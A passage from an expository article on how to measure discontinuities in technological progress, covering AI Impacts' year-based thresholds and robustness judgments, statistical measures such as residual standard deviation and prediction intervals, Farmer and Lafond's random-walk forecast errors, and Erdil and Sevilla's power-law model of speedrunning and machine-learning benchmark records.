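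The result also depends on assumptions about the noise. Warm years tend to follow warm years, partly because the oceans respond slowly. When the researchers instead treated each year's deviation as independent and used a model that let the lines jump at the breaks, they found extra changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. A check of the residuals showed that the independence assumption was false.

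### Too few records for a test

Record series are usually far too short for these methods. Superconductivity had seven records before the 1987 jump, and structure height had three before the Pyramid of Djoser. The slow stretches of land speed have four records (August 1939 to 5 October 1964) and three records (November 1965 to 1983). The Chow test cannot be calculated with four points, because the two lines pass through them exactly and leave no residuals. With 54 values, the warming test could detect only a doubling of the rate.

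Repeating the standing record in the years between records would lengthen a series without adding information. It would also make the errors much more strongly linked, because each record would be repeated until someone beat it. Each year's best performance, including in years without a new record, would be a better source of extra data, but few historical sources list it.

Very large changes in a trend are visible without a statistical test. The land speed record, for example, rose about ninety times as fast in 1964 and 1965 as in the preceding 25 years. It is usually harder to decide which of two or three visible bends should count as the start of the trend, and a test on the few available data points rarely settles that.

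A researcher can instead list the start dates that would have seemed reasonable to someone who had only the records before the jump, and calculate the jump's size from each. The 1987 superconductor is 61 to 140 years ahead when measured from the three start dates above, so it is a discontinuity on all of them, though not always a large one. The first ThrustSSC record ranges from seven years late to 133 years early, so no single figure describes it well.

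## Deciding whether a jump counts as large

AI Impacts classifies jumps using two fixed thresholds. A jump of ten or more years of progress at the prior rate is a substantial discontinuity. Substantial discontinuities are large if they reach a hundred years and moderate if they don't. Because the thresholds are fixed, researchers who agree on the records, the trend's shape and its start date will classify the jumps in the same way.

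A discontinuity is labeled "robust" if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend. Grace made those judgments for the published list.

### Judging whether a jump is robust

A record can be far ahead of the best-guess trend without being very surprising if the earlier records fit several trends about equally well. AI Impacts therefore asks whether the new record lies well outside the plausible continuations of the past trend. For example, there may be so few earlier records that any prior rate between 0.5 and 4 units a year is plausible. A gain of 30 units, days after the last record, would then equal between 7.5 and 60 years of progress, and the true rate may have been the fast one. A gain of 600 units would equal at least 150 years of progress even at the fastest rate.

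Grace requires a larger jump when the trend is more ambiguous, because she is less surprised by a departure from a noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent series. The researchers recorded brief reasons for most of the judgments, and these show what these terms mean in practice.

Two airplanes show the effect of a short and sparse series. The Fairey Delta 2, which broke the airspeed record in 1956, and Concorde, which broke the record for crossing the Atlantic with passengers in 1973, were each 19 years ahead of their trends. Grace judged the Fairey Delta 2's jump, which followed some sixty earlier records, to be robust. She did not judge Concorde's jump robust. Its trend had five records, the last of them fifteen years old, and a more gradual rise is easy to imagine across a gap that long.

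The steamship *Oregon* raised the transatlantic speed record from 17.1 to 18.6 knots in 1884, a jump equal to ten years of progress at the prior rate. The jump looked surprising, but it may have been no larger than the usual scatter around the trend. That judgment was made by eye, and the residual standard deviation, which measures the scatter, can replace part of it.

Some trends were unclear because a jump had just happened, as with the Meidum Pyramid. In 1942 a V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometers, twice the height of the Paris Gun's shells, and was 120 years ahead of the trend in altitude. But the Paris Gun had itself been a jump of 227 years. Other trends were unclear because they had stalled. The Washington Monument was 106 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but no structure had set a new record for more than five centuries, so there was no steady progress to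 compare it with.

A jump can be large enough to count as robust even if the prior trend is poor. The prior trend had only four records for the first intercontinental missile and three for the Pyramid of Djoser, but Grace judged both jumps robust because they were so large. She also judged the Eiffel Tower's 54-year jump among structures still standing to be robust, although the researchers noted that its prior trend of only four records made this a little questionable.

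Grace expects corrections to the data to change the list of ten large, robust events by one or two at most, and would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. Her estimate is less informative about the borderline judgments among smaller jumps. A second person could test those judgments by assessing the same jumps without seeing her answers.

### What the thresholds do to the count

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more in its 38 trends. The count shrinks quickly as the standard rises.

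| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Counting only robust jumps removes more than three quarters of the jumps but only four of the 20 trends. Most trends with a non-robust jump therefore also have a robust one. Repeated jumps are much rarer among robust jumps, partly because a first jump makes it harder to classify a second as robust.

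Large jumps are robust more often than moderate ones, at 14 of 39 (36 percent) compared with 6 of 49 (12 percent). One would expect this if a jump must be larger to count as robust when the earlier trend is ambiguous. The 14 large, robust jumps come from ten events, since the Pyramid of Djoser appears in three series and the *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop transatlantic flight appear in two each.

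Many jumps lie close to a threshold. Raising the lower threshold from 10 to 15 years would cut the number of jumps from 88 to 73. One of the jumps removed, the Empire State Building in the series for buildings, is about 9.6 years before rounding. Raising the upper threshold from 100 to 150 years would cut the large jumps from 39 to 31 and remove the George Washington Bridge and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 from the list of ten events.

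The choice of trend changes the total by a similar amount. Royal Navy warships account for 19 of the 88 jumps, eleven in tonnage and eight in displacement, although the summary of the ship study lists only six for displacement. All 19 fall below ten years on the hyperbolic trend, and excluding them would leave 69. Splitting the land speed series into several trends produces four jumps that are not among the 88, and including them would bring the total to 92.

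The group had earlier reported 68 jumps of more than ten years, in 17 trends, including 37 of more than a hundred years, in 13 trends. Since then the number of large jumps has risen by two and the number of moderate ones from 31 to 49, so the total for moderate jumps is less settled. Grace also notes that the project's methods are more systematic than in its early days and now find many cases that don't look remarkable to the naked eye, and that it is less clear how important these are.

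### Why ten years and a hundred

AI Impacts states the thresholds in its methodology without deriving them, but they are older than most of the results. Discover reported the same two thresholds when the group had listed only two large discontinuities, so nobody chose them to produce a particular count from the later cases.

A practical argument for using a fixed number of years as the threshold is that a ten-year jump in any field brings a capability ten years earlier than expected by someone planning a shipyard or an air defense on the old trend. A fixed threshold also stops researchers from adjusting the standard to each case.

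A jump of a given number of years requires a much larger improvement in a fast-growing metric than in a slow-growing one. If a metric doubles every d years, a jump of N years multiplies the record by 2 to the power N/d, or slightly more if time has passed since the last record.

| Prior rate | Gain needed for a ten-year jump | Gain needed for a hundred-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year | 1 percent | 11 percent |
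| 1 percent a year | 10 percent | 2.7 times |
| 5 percent a year | 1.6 times | 130 times |
| Doubling every ten years | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| Doubling every two years | 32 times | about 10^15 times |

In the bottom row, a new record a thousand times as good as the last would be only 20 years ahead, so a technology there could probably never produce a large discontinuity. In the top row, an 11 percent improvement is enough to count as one. Explosives were close to the top row before 1945, when their power per weight doubled about every 600 years, so an explosive 13 percent more powerful than the best one of 1942 would have been a large discontinuity.

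A jump's size in years depends heavily on the prior rate of progress, as two of AI Impacts' cases show. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then standing, at about 153 meters, some two meters taller than the previous record holder. AI Impacts counts this as a large discontinuity of 138 years, because the prior trend had gained only 146 meters in more than 11,000 years. AI Impacts also tracked the group index of light, which is how many times slower a light pulse travels through a material than through empty space. In 1999 an experiment raised the record from 3,000 to 17.6 million, nearly 6,000 times the old record. The metric had been rising so fast that this was a jump of only 37 years, a moderate discontinuity.

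Critics of the investigation have argued that a standard in calendar years nearly excludes recent technologies because they tend to improve quickly, with the fastest AI trends an extreme case. One proposed remedy is to replace calendar years with an index of general technological progress, so that a year of rapid change counts for more than a year in the Middle Ages. Someone would first have to build that index, and its weights would be at least as open to dispute as the thresholds.

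The dates of the jumps weakly support the complaint. Grace found that most discontinuities happened after 1800, but their rate has not obviously risen since then, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happened by 1960. If fast progress makes jumps smaller in years, recent decades should have fewer of them. But nine events are too few to establish a decline, and many trends in the collection ended before the present.

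A threshold in years can also be too high for a smooth series. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so steadily that a point in 2008, only four years ahead of the trend, stood out to Grace. That lead falls well short of a moderate discontinuity, but it would be easier to spot on a graph than many 20-year jumps in other series.

### Other measures of largeness

Size in years is one of several measures of a jump. The simplest alternative is to divide the new record by the last one. Another is to divide the units gained in the jump by all the units gained earlier on the same trend, counting from the start date. On an exponential trend, the researcher counts doublings instead of units.

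| Event | New record / last record | Jump / earlier progress on the trend | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral, 1569 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 138 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 132 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 140 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 (tonnage) | 6.0 | 1.9 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 32 | 139 | 2,085 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 2,400 | 6.0 | about 7,000 |
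| Slow light, 1999 | about 5,900 | 1.2 | 37 |

Slow light is the largest jump by ratio, the telegraph by earlier progress, and nuclear weapons by years. The cathedral, the bridge and the superconductor are nearly equal in years, but of the three, only the cathedral is negligible by the other two measures.

A researcher can calculate the ratio from two records without a trend, even when the early history is lost. But the ratio doesn't account for the field's normal pace, and accounting for that pace was the reason for using years.

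The ratio of a jump to all earlier progress is a useful check on the jump's size in years, because it doesn't depend on how long the earlier progress took. It equals the number of years of progress in the jump divided by the length of the prior trend, so centuries of slow progress cannot inflate it. Starting the telegraph's prior trend in 1493 instead of 1841 would raise the size of the 1858 jump from 2,085 years to about 19,000, because the trend would then include centuries in which ships got faster very slowly. The ratio would fall from 139 to 53. Because the start date affects the two measures in opposite directions, a jump that is large on both is hard to attribute to the choice of start date.

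A variant compares the jump with the largest earlier step in the series. Before 1987, the highest known temperature of superconduction had never risen by more than 12 kelvin in a single step. That year it rose by 58, almost five times as much. This variant works poorly when records are missing, because a gap merges several steps into one, and the next jump is then compared with a step that is too large. Grace suggests studying the sizes of all the steps in a trend, both small and large. If they followed a recognizable distribution, the small steps could be used to estimate how often to expect a very large one, without setting a threshold.

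#### Share of all progress

A researcher can also measure how much of a trend's total progress came from its jumps. AI Impacts calculates that large, robust discontinuities contributed 14 percent of a trend's progress on average, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. The average includes trends with no such jump, which were the majority. Among the rest, the share was 38 percent.

These jumps made up only 1.4 percent of the new records in an average trend and occurred about once per thousand years per trend. Grace puts the chance that a given level of progress arises in a large, robust discontinuity at 14 percent. A forecaster who wants to know whether a jump is likely next year would start from the yearly rate, but one who expects a metric to reach a certain level eventually, and wants to know how it will get there, would start from the 14 percent. Both numbers are probably too high for technology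 in general, because of how the group chose its trends.

A jump's share of total progress changes as a series continues. The first telegraph cable raised the speed of a short message by about 440 knots, which was nearly all the progress since 1841. Eight years later, the second cable added about 35,000 knots, and the first cable's share fell to 1 percent. Measured in logarithms, its share is still 43 percent, because the first cable multiplied the speed by 32 and the second by 78. A share is therefore best for describing a finished period, and anyone reporting one needs to state whether it counts units or doublings.

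### Jumps with poor data

Sempere has objected that the robust label is too strict because it excludes jumps that probably happened but have scarce or ambiguous records. His example is the price of books after the invention of printing, which AI Impacts does not list as a large, robust discontinuity.

Grace agrees that the real price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the invention of the printing press, although it had recently been rising. But there had been a similarly large drop not long before, reportedly when paper replaced parchment. The second drop is not unusual in so short a history, and she thinks the data are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The number of books doesn't settle the question either, although its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

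The two positions are compatible if "not robust" means unproven. AI Impacts says it is more interested in clear departures from established trends than in trends that are noisy or hard to extrapolate, and for that purpose it is right to leave book prices out. The label is misleading only if someone reads the 20 robust jumps as the number that really occurred. Some of the other 68 are probably real and some are probably products of bad records, but the count doesn't show which.

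Sempere also tried a method that does not need good data. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged whether it had a discontinuity. He thought that 19 did, including 12 with big discontinuities, and that another 13 might have. Eight of the 50 were also among AI Impacts' cases. Sempere rated seven of the eight as having plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust.

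The disagreement over the other cases could mean that poor data hide real jumps, as he argues, or that general histories make inventions sound more sudden than they were. He suspects that he errs toward finding jumps because he has an interest in them. Whitney's cotton gin is a warning for his method, since it is much more famous than its measured jump would justify. Eight cases are too few to tell which error is more common.

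### Continuous for whom

A critic of Sempere's survey objected that almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough archival work, hindsight and choice of variables. Even the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic would pass, because some number, such as the count of cases in the pandemic, follows a smooth curve. A few specialists may have watched that number rise without knowing what it would lead to, but the critic doubted that this makes the result continuous in any useful sense. The critic thought it better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they made decisions. Progress in ships, for example, may have been gradual for European shipbuilders but sudden for the Aztecs.

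Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away this way. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, and he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. Radar also affected the Germans' decisions, since their submarines became much less effective. He treated the Wright brothers' successive airplanes the same way. If he had been too ready to see continuity, he said, his 12 big discontinuities out of 50 would be a minimum. He conceded that the complaint might apply to parts of AI Impacts' work, such as its treatment of printing.

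That is a fair defense of his classifications, but it doesn't answer the critic's main point. A jump's size in years compares a new record with earlier records, while how sudden the change is for a group of people depends on which records they saw. If an epidemic's cases double every three days and each day's count is exactly on trend, the size of every jump is zero. But a government that checks the figures once a month sees them rise about a thousandfold between checks.

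Part of the disagreement is about which metric to use. Crude automobiles existed for years with little effect on the use of horses, then became good enough to replace them. The speed and reliability of cars could have improved smoothly while the share of journeys made by car rose sharply. A researcher who cares about the effect on horse breeders should measure that share, and can then detect the jump with the usual calculation of years of progress at the prior rate.

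The other part is about the observer's information, which the measure can take into account by including only the records a particular group knew about. For the Aztecs, that series contained no European ships until the first ones arrived. Calculating from the full record is still useful because it separates two kinds of surprise. Some people are surprised by a jump they could have anticipated from records they did not look at, and better monitoring could prevent that. When a jump could not have been anticipated even from the full record, monitoring that metric more closely would not help, although watching a related one might, as with rocket speeds before the first intercontinental missile.

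## Measuring a jump against the noise in the trend

AI Impacts judged by eye that the steamship *Oregon*'s ten-year lead might be no larger than the usual scatter of the records. A researcher can instead measure the scatter and compare the new record's lead with it.

The residual standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of the residuals, the gaps between the records and the trend. For a least-squares line, one adds up the squared residuals, divides by the number of records minus two, and takes the square root. The two allows for the line's height and slope, which the fitting has already adjusted to make the residuals small. The distance of a new record from the trend, in standard deviations, is then:

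z = (y1 − ŷ) / σ

Here y1 is the new record and ŷ is the value that the trend predicts for its date.

The invented series used earlier has records of 100, 102, 104, 106 and 118, ten years apart. Its least-squares line has values of 98, 102, 106, 110 and 114, so the residuals are 2, 0, −2, −4 and 4. Their squares add up to 40. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a σ of 3.65. The next record is 124, which is 8 units above the line's value of 116 for that year, so its z is 2.2.

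The size in years measures how far ahead of the trend a record is, and the z measures how surprising that lead is, given how widely the earlier records scattered around the trend.

### Turning standard deviations into years

Measured from the line, the size in years is (y1 − ŷ) / r, with no subtraction for elapsed time. The numerator equals z × σ, which gives:

size in years = z × σ / r

The factor σ/r is the noise expressed in years, which is the time the prior trend takes to gain one standard deviation. For an exponential trend, the same formula works in logarithms, with g in place of r.

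In the invented series, σ/r is 3.65 / 0.4, or 9.1 years. Multiplying this by the jump's size of 2.2 standard deviations gives 20 years, which matches the earlier measurement from the trend line. Measuring from the last record gave only 10 years, so the conversion works only if the jump's size in standard deviations and its size in years are measured from the same prediction.

Because σ/r varies between trends, a jump can be large by one measure and small by the other. Suppose two series each gain 40 units one year after a record that lay exactly on the trend.

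| | Slow, noisy series | Fast, smooth series |
|---|---|---|
| Prior rate, r | 1 unit a year | 10 units a year |
| Residual standard deviation, σ | 30 units | 2 units |
| Lead over the prediction | 39 units | 30 units |
| Size in years | 39 | 3 |
| z | 1.3 | 15 |
| Noise in years, σ/r | 30 | 0.2 |

By AI Impacts' thresholds, the 39-year jump in the slow series is a moderate discontinuity and the 3-year jump in the fast series is not a discontinuity. But if the residuals follow a normal distribution, about one value in ten lies at least 1.3 standard deviations above the trend line, as the 39-year jump does, so that jump is unremarkable. The 3-year jump lies 15 standard deviations above the line, which should almost never occur by chance, so it is strong evidence that something changed.

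### Why σ is too small for judging a forecast

Dividing by σ treats the trend as known exactly. In practice the researcher estimates it from a handful of records and then extends it past the last one, which adds two sources of error. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, gives the formula that includes them:

standard error of the prediction = σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

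Here n is the number of earlier records, x is the date of the new one, x̄ is the average of the earlier dates, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The 1 under the root accounts for the ordinary scatter of a new value. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from x̄.

The researcher has also estimated σ, and an estimate from few records may be much too small. Student's t distribution accounts for this by giving large deviations a higher probability than the normal distribution does. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here n − 2. A 95 percent prediction interval extends above and below the predicted value by the standard error times a multiplier from this distribution. The multiplier is 3.18 for five records, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution.

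For the record of 124, the standard error of the prediction is 3.65 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.625), or 4.9 units, so the record is only 1.6 standard errors above the line. The chance of a value at least that high is about 10 percent by Student's t with three degrees of freedom, compared with 1.4 percent using the z of 2.2 and a normal distribution. The 95 percent prediction interval runs from 100 to 132, which includes values below the previous record of 118.

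The next table applies the formula to records set once a year. It shows how many σ a new value must lie from the line to fall outside the 95 percent interval.

| Earlier records | One year after the last record | As many years after the last record as there are records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

With enough data, the extra terms hardly matter. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* (SLR is simple linear regression) relates deaths from skin cancer to latitude in 49 American states. The 95 percent interval for a new place at 40 degrees north, near the average latitude, spans 78 deaths per 10 million people. At 28 degrees north, it spans 82. Few record series have as many as 49 entries, so the extra terms can matter more for them.

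The formula assumes that the true relationship is a straight line and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Penn State adds that the new value should lie within the range of the data. A new record always falls outside that range because it comes after the data used to fit the trend.

Prediction intervals are usually too narrow even for ordinary data. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), a review, reports that more than 5 percent of later observations typically fall outside 95 percent intervals. Forecasters choose the model that best fits the past, then calculate the interval as if they had known it was right. The model may also stop applying. In one of Chatfield's examples, neural networks forecasting airline data made errors about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them.

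In another of his examples, a statistician compared ten economic models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals included the actual price. About a fifth of the total uncertainty came from the scatter within a chosen model, and the rest from not knowing which model to use. A researcher who is unsure whether a trend is linear or exponential should therefore calculate z for both, as with the jump's size in years.

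### When the shocks accumulate

Regression also assumes that each residual is a temporary error. If shocks last, a fitted line makes the series look much steadier than it is. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) found that a regression on time appeared to explain a good part of the movement in random walks with no trend. The residuals varied only about 14 percent as much as the original series, and the paper showed that the cycles visible in them were an artifact of the method.

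Farmer and Lafond therefore derived a different formula for forecast errors, based on the random walk with drift described earlier, where the values are natural logarithms of a technology's unit cost. K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A forecaster estimates the drift from the m most recent yearly changes and forecasts h years ahead.

The shocks of the next h years add up. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of a sum of independent shocks is the sum of their variances, so this part of the error has a variance of h × K². The estimated drift is wrong too. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by h, which adds h² × K²/m. Together:

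variance of the forecast error = K² × A, where A = h + h²/m

With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1K one year ahead, 3.2K five years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead. With m = 33, the typical error twenty years ahead is 5.7K. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, so the error divided by K√A, using the estimated K, follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Fitting a straight line to a random walk with drift understates the forecast error. If the walk runs for 60 years and its yearly changes have standard deviation K, its residuals around a least-squares line have a standard deviation of about 2K. Twenty years ahead, the regression formula gives a typical error of about 2.2K, whereas the random walk formula gives 5.2K. A jump that seems to be five standard errors from the line would be about two under the random walk formula.

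#### The data and the tests

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, which excluded crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Many of the cost series have only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test the model on one technology alone.

The formula solves this problem because, if the model is right, errors divided by K√A follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon, so one can pool them. Farmer and Lafond did this with their 6,391 forecasts of past costs. The squared errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, but were around twice the predicted size.

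The cause appears to be that changes in neighboring years are correlated, which the simple random walk leaves out. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for the share of each year's shock that recurs the following year. They simulated data for the same technologies over the same lengths of time, made the same forecasts, and compared the errors with the real ones. They firmly rejected a θ of 0, while a θ of 0.63 matched the real errors at nearly all horizons and gave a distribution consistent with Student's t.

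They chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so the agreement is partly built in, but a single parameter shared by 53 technologies could easily have failed to match the errors at twenty horizons. Averaging direct estimates for the individual technologies gives only about 0.25, which the test of the error distribution rejects. At long horizons, a θ of 0.63 makes the typical error about 40 percent larger than the simple formula does, but one year ahead it makes almost no difference.

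Forecast errors shrank as the forecasters used more past years of data, up to the 16 years they tested. The forecasts had no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead, but further out, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

Knowing how much of a product people have made hardly reduces forecast errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, tests Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production to date grows. It reports that forecasts using Wright's law did only slightly better than extrapolating over time, and that the two usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. A jump that surprises someone extrapolating over time would therefore usually surprise someone forecasting from production as well.

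#### Noise in years for real technologies

We can calculate σ/r for real technologies from Farmer and Lafond's estimates of the yearly rate and yearly noise, with K in place of σ. If a technology jumps ten years ahead in a single year, it makes eleven years of progress that year.

| | Transistors | Primary aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Yearly noise, K | 0.24 | 0.08 |
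| Noise in years | about 0.5 | about 4 |
| Cost after a ten-year jump in one year | 1/245 of the old cost | 80 percent of the old cost |
| Distance from the forecast | 21 K | 2.5 K |

The same ten years would be inconceivable for transistors and only mildly surprising for aluminum.

Most of the 53 technologies differ less from each other than these two do. Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress comes with more noise, and that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. By that formula, K equals 1.2 years of progress for a technology improving at 5 percent a year, and 0.8 years for one improving at 50 percent. A ten-year jump in one year would be about 9 or 12 K from the forecast, so it should practically never occur if the shocks are normally distributed. AI Impacts found many jumps of that size, but usually on other kinds of metric, and in trends it had picked because they seemed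 likely to contain jumps.

### Placing a jump in the distribution of errors

To judge a jump with this model, a researcher takes logarithms of the yearly values and calculates the average and standard deviation of the yearly changes up to the last value before the jump. The researcher then extends the trend at that average rate to the date of the new value, divides the forecast error by K√A, and looks up the result in Student's t distribution.

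Farmer and Lafond published the inputs needed to work through an example for solar modules. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the preceding 33 yearly changes, its logarithm had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, with a K of 0.15. Suppose the price had halved by 2014. Its logarithm would have fallen by 0.69 instead of 0.10, a forecast error of 0.59. The standard error one year ahead, K√A, is 0.15 × √(1 + 1/33), or 0.152, so the price would be 3.9 standard errors below the forecast. With 32 degrees of freedom, the chance of a price at least that far below the forecast is roughly one in 4,000.

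At the prior rate, the price takes 6.9 years to halve, so halving in one year would have put it 5.9 years ahead of the trend. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. To be ten years ahead, the price would have had to fall by two thirds in that one year.

The elapsed time affects this comparison, as it does the jump's size in years. If the price had taken five years to halve, it would have been 1.9 years ahead of the trend and about half a standard error from the forecast.

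The assumption about θ becomes important at longer horizons. Using a θ of 0.63, Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5 percent that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With a θ of 0 and the same other inputs, the probability would be about 1 percent.

A probability of one in 4,000 applies to a year chosen in advance. In a thousand yearly forecasts, an event that rare has a 22 percent chance of occurring at least once. Researchers usually examine a jump because it already looks large, so they need a stricter threshold, as they do when searching for a break date. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent across a series of 50 records, the threshold for each record has to be about 0.1 percent. On a normal distribution, that is a z of 3.1, compared with 1.6 for a single record tested at 5 percent.

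### Why record series do not fit the assumptions

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) defines a technology's long-run trend using only its record-breaking values. It describes such trends as random walks around an exponential, citing Farmer and Lafond among others. This can only be an approximation, because a random walk sometimes steps backward, which a series of records never does.

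The residuals of a record series are neither symmetric nor independent. After a record far above the trend, every later record has to be higher, so the residuals stay positive at least until the trend reaches that record's level. Ten records that all lie above the line because of one early success contain much less information about the noise than ten independent measurements.

The value of σ also depends on which dates the researcher includes. Imagine a record that rises by 100 units on the first day of each century and at no other time. If the data include only the dates of new records, the points lie exactly on a line and σ is zero. If the data repeat the standing record for every year, σ is about 29. The rate is 1 unit a year in both cases, so this could be the slow, noisy series from the comparison above. The choice of dates should match the question. To judge a new record, one should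 compare it with earlier records on the days they were set, but a forecast of the standing record in a given year should also allow for the time since the last record.

#### Jumps that are much larger than the rest

A normal distribution gives almost no probability to very large deviations. Chatfield warns that real errors are often skewed or heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than a normal distribution implies. Taking logarithms often removes the skew, especially in series that cannot go below zero and grow by a percentage each year, but it does not necessarily remove heavy tails.

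Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors. In their simulations, heavy-tailed shocks increased the errors mainly at short horizons. The real errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than the model predicted, though still within the range that chance could explain. Heavy tails could therefore still play a modest role at the short horizons where a sudden jump appears. The data are also poorly suited to detecting events that occur once a century, because they cover 53 steadily improving technologies, mostly followed for a couple of decades.

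A cautious researcher can use Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. In any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/z² of the values lie more than z standard deviations from the mean. The z of 15 in the fast series would still be rare, with a probability of at most about 0.4 percent. For a z of 3.9, the limit is 6.6 percent, far above one in 4,000.

In 1988, Gardner, of the University of Houston, used Chebyshev's inequality to build prediction intervals for 111 series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods. His 95 percent intervals extended 4.5 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, as the inequality requires, and contained 95.8 percent of the later observations. Normal errors would almost never be that large, so the fact that about 4 percent of observations fell outside suggests that σ estimated from past data was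 often much too small. Chatfield objects that such intervals can become so wide that they show little except that the future is very uncertain.

#### An old jump in the prior trend

An earlier jump makes σ larger and the next jump less surprising. Take a long series that is perfectly smooth except for a jump of 40 units halfway through. A least-squares line fits the step poorly, so σ is about 10 units. If a second jump of 40 units follows at the end, it reaches only about 30 units above the line, because the line overshoots the last value before the jump. The second jump's z is therefore about 3, even though the series was smooth apart from the first jump.

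In the invented series with the record of 118, the first four records lie exactly on a line, so the σ of 3.65 comes entirely from the fifth. Whether 124 is surprising depends on whether 118 was ordinary noise or an earlier jump, and five records are too few to tell.

The researcher can start the prior trend after the old jump, or leave the jump out of the estimate of σ. Both choices assume that such jumps are not part of the normal pattern. If the series has jumped three times in a century, a fourth jump is to be expected, and a σ that leaves out the first three would make it look much more unusual than it is. Reporting z with and without the old jump shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

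### Comparing a record with the sizes of earlier records

Another approach is to compare a new record's improvement with earlier improvements. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Each game has many records with exact dates, whereas most technologies have only a few. They used 1,731 records from 25 categories, each a game with a particular set of rules.

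Their model says how large the next improvement should be, given how many records there have been:

ln(improvement) = α + β × ln(t) + ε

The improvement is the logarithm of the ratio of the old record time to the new one, which for small gains is about the same as the fraction of time saved. Here t is the number of records so far, α and β are constants for each category, and ε is normal noise. The model assumes that the constants vary around averages shared by all categories, so the estimates for a category with few records also use data from the others.

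The average β for the first 50 records was −0.93, so improvements shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of records. The first improvement typically saved about 8 percent of the time and the tenth about 1 percent. This power law gives a baseline for judging the next record.

The noise, ε, determines how unusual a jump is. Its standard deviation is about 1, so an improvement 2.7 times the typical size is only one standard deviation above average, and 95 percent of improvements fall between about a seventh of the typical size and seven times it. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times as large as recent ones should occur about once in 50 records.

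They also fitted the model to machine learning, using records on 435 benchmarks (standard tests scored as a percentage) from the website Papers with Code up to November 2021. The standard deviation of the noise was again about 1. No benchmark had more than 14 records, so the data could not show whether improvements shrink by a power law or exponentially. These figures predate the current generation of AI systems, so they do not measure any jump since then.

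#### How the verdict changes

In the fast, smooth series, the usual gain was 10 units and the new record gained 40, for a z of 15. Suppose that series had only three or four earlier records, and that its improvements vary as much as those in speedrunning, where their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1. The new gain is four times the typical one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the gain is about 1.4 standard deviations above average on the log scale. About one improvement in twelve would be at least as large.

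The two results differ because they are based on different estimates of the noise. The z of 15 is based on this series' own few records, which are very regular but may be so by luck. The z of 1.4 is based on other series, which may vary more than this one. If this series had 50 records as regular as the first few, its own noise would be the better guide, and a jump of 40 units would again be astonishing.

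This model suits record series better than regression in one respect, because an improvement can never be negative. It also allows for large improvements early on. But it models only the size of the next record, not its date. In the series that gains 100 units once a century, a gain of 40 one year after the last record is smaller than usual, and is surprising only because it came so soon. Erdil and Sevilla forecast the dates with a separate model.

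Records in speedrunning and machine learning don't fit a simple model in which each attempt is a random draw from the same distribution. Under that model, records quickly become rare. If 10 percent of possible attempts would beat the current record, beating it takes about ten tries. On average, only 5 percent would beat the next record, and beating that takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that under this model the waiting times eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 from one record to the next, but in both fields the waits stayed about constant or lengthened slowly. The model could fit if the number of attempts grew over time, but if that number can be set freely, the model can fit any series of records.

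The power law predicts the largest jumps poorly. Erdil and Sevilla tested it by fitting the first ten records in each speedrunning category and forecasting the remaining 1,481 improvements. The power law's average absolute error was 0.59 percent, against 0.77 percent for a forecast of no improvement. When they squared the errors, which gives more weight to large ones, the figures were 3.20 and 3.33 percent. A few very large improvements caused most of the squared error, and none of the models they tried predicted them. Several categories also switched suddenly from slow to fast progress, but Erdil and Sevilla left these breaks out of the model because there were too few to study.

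### Choosing between the two measures

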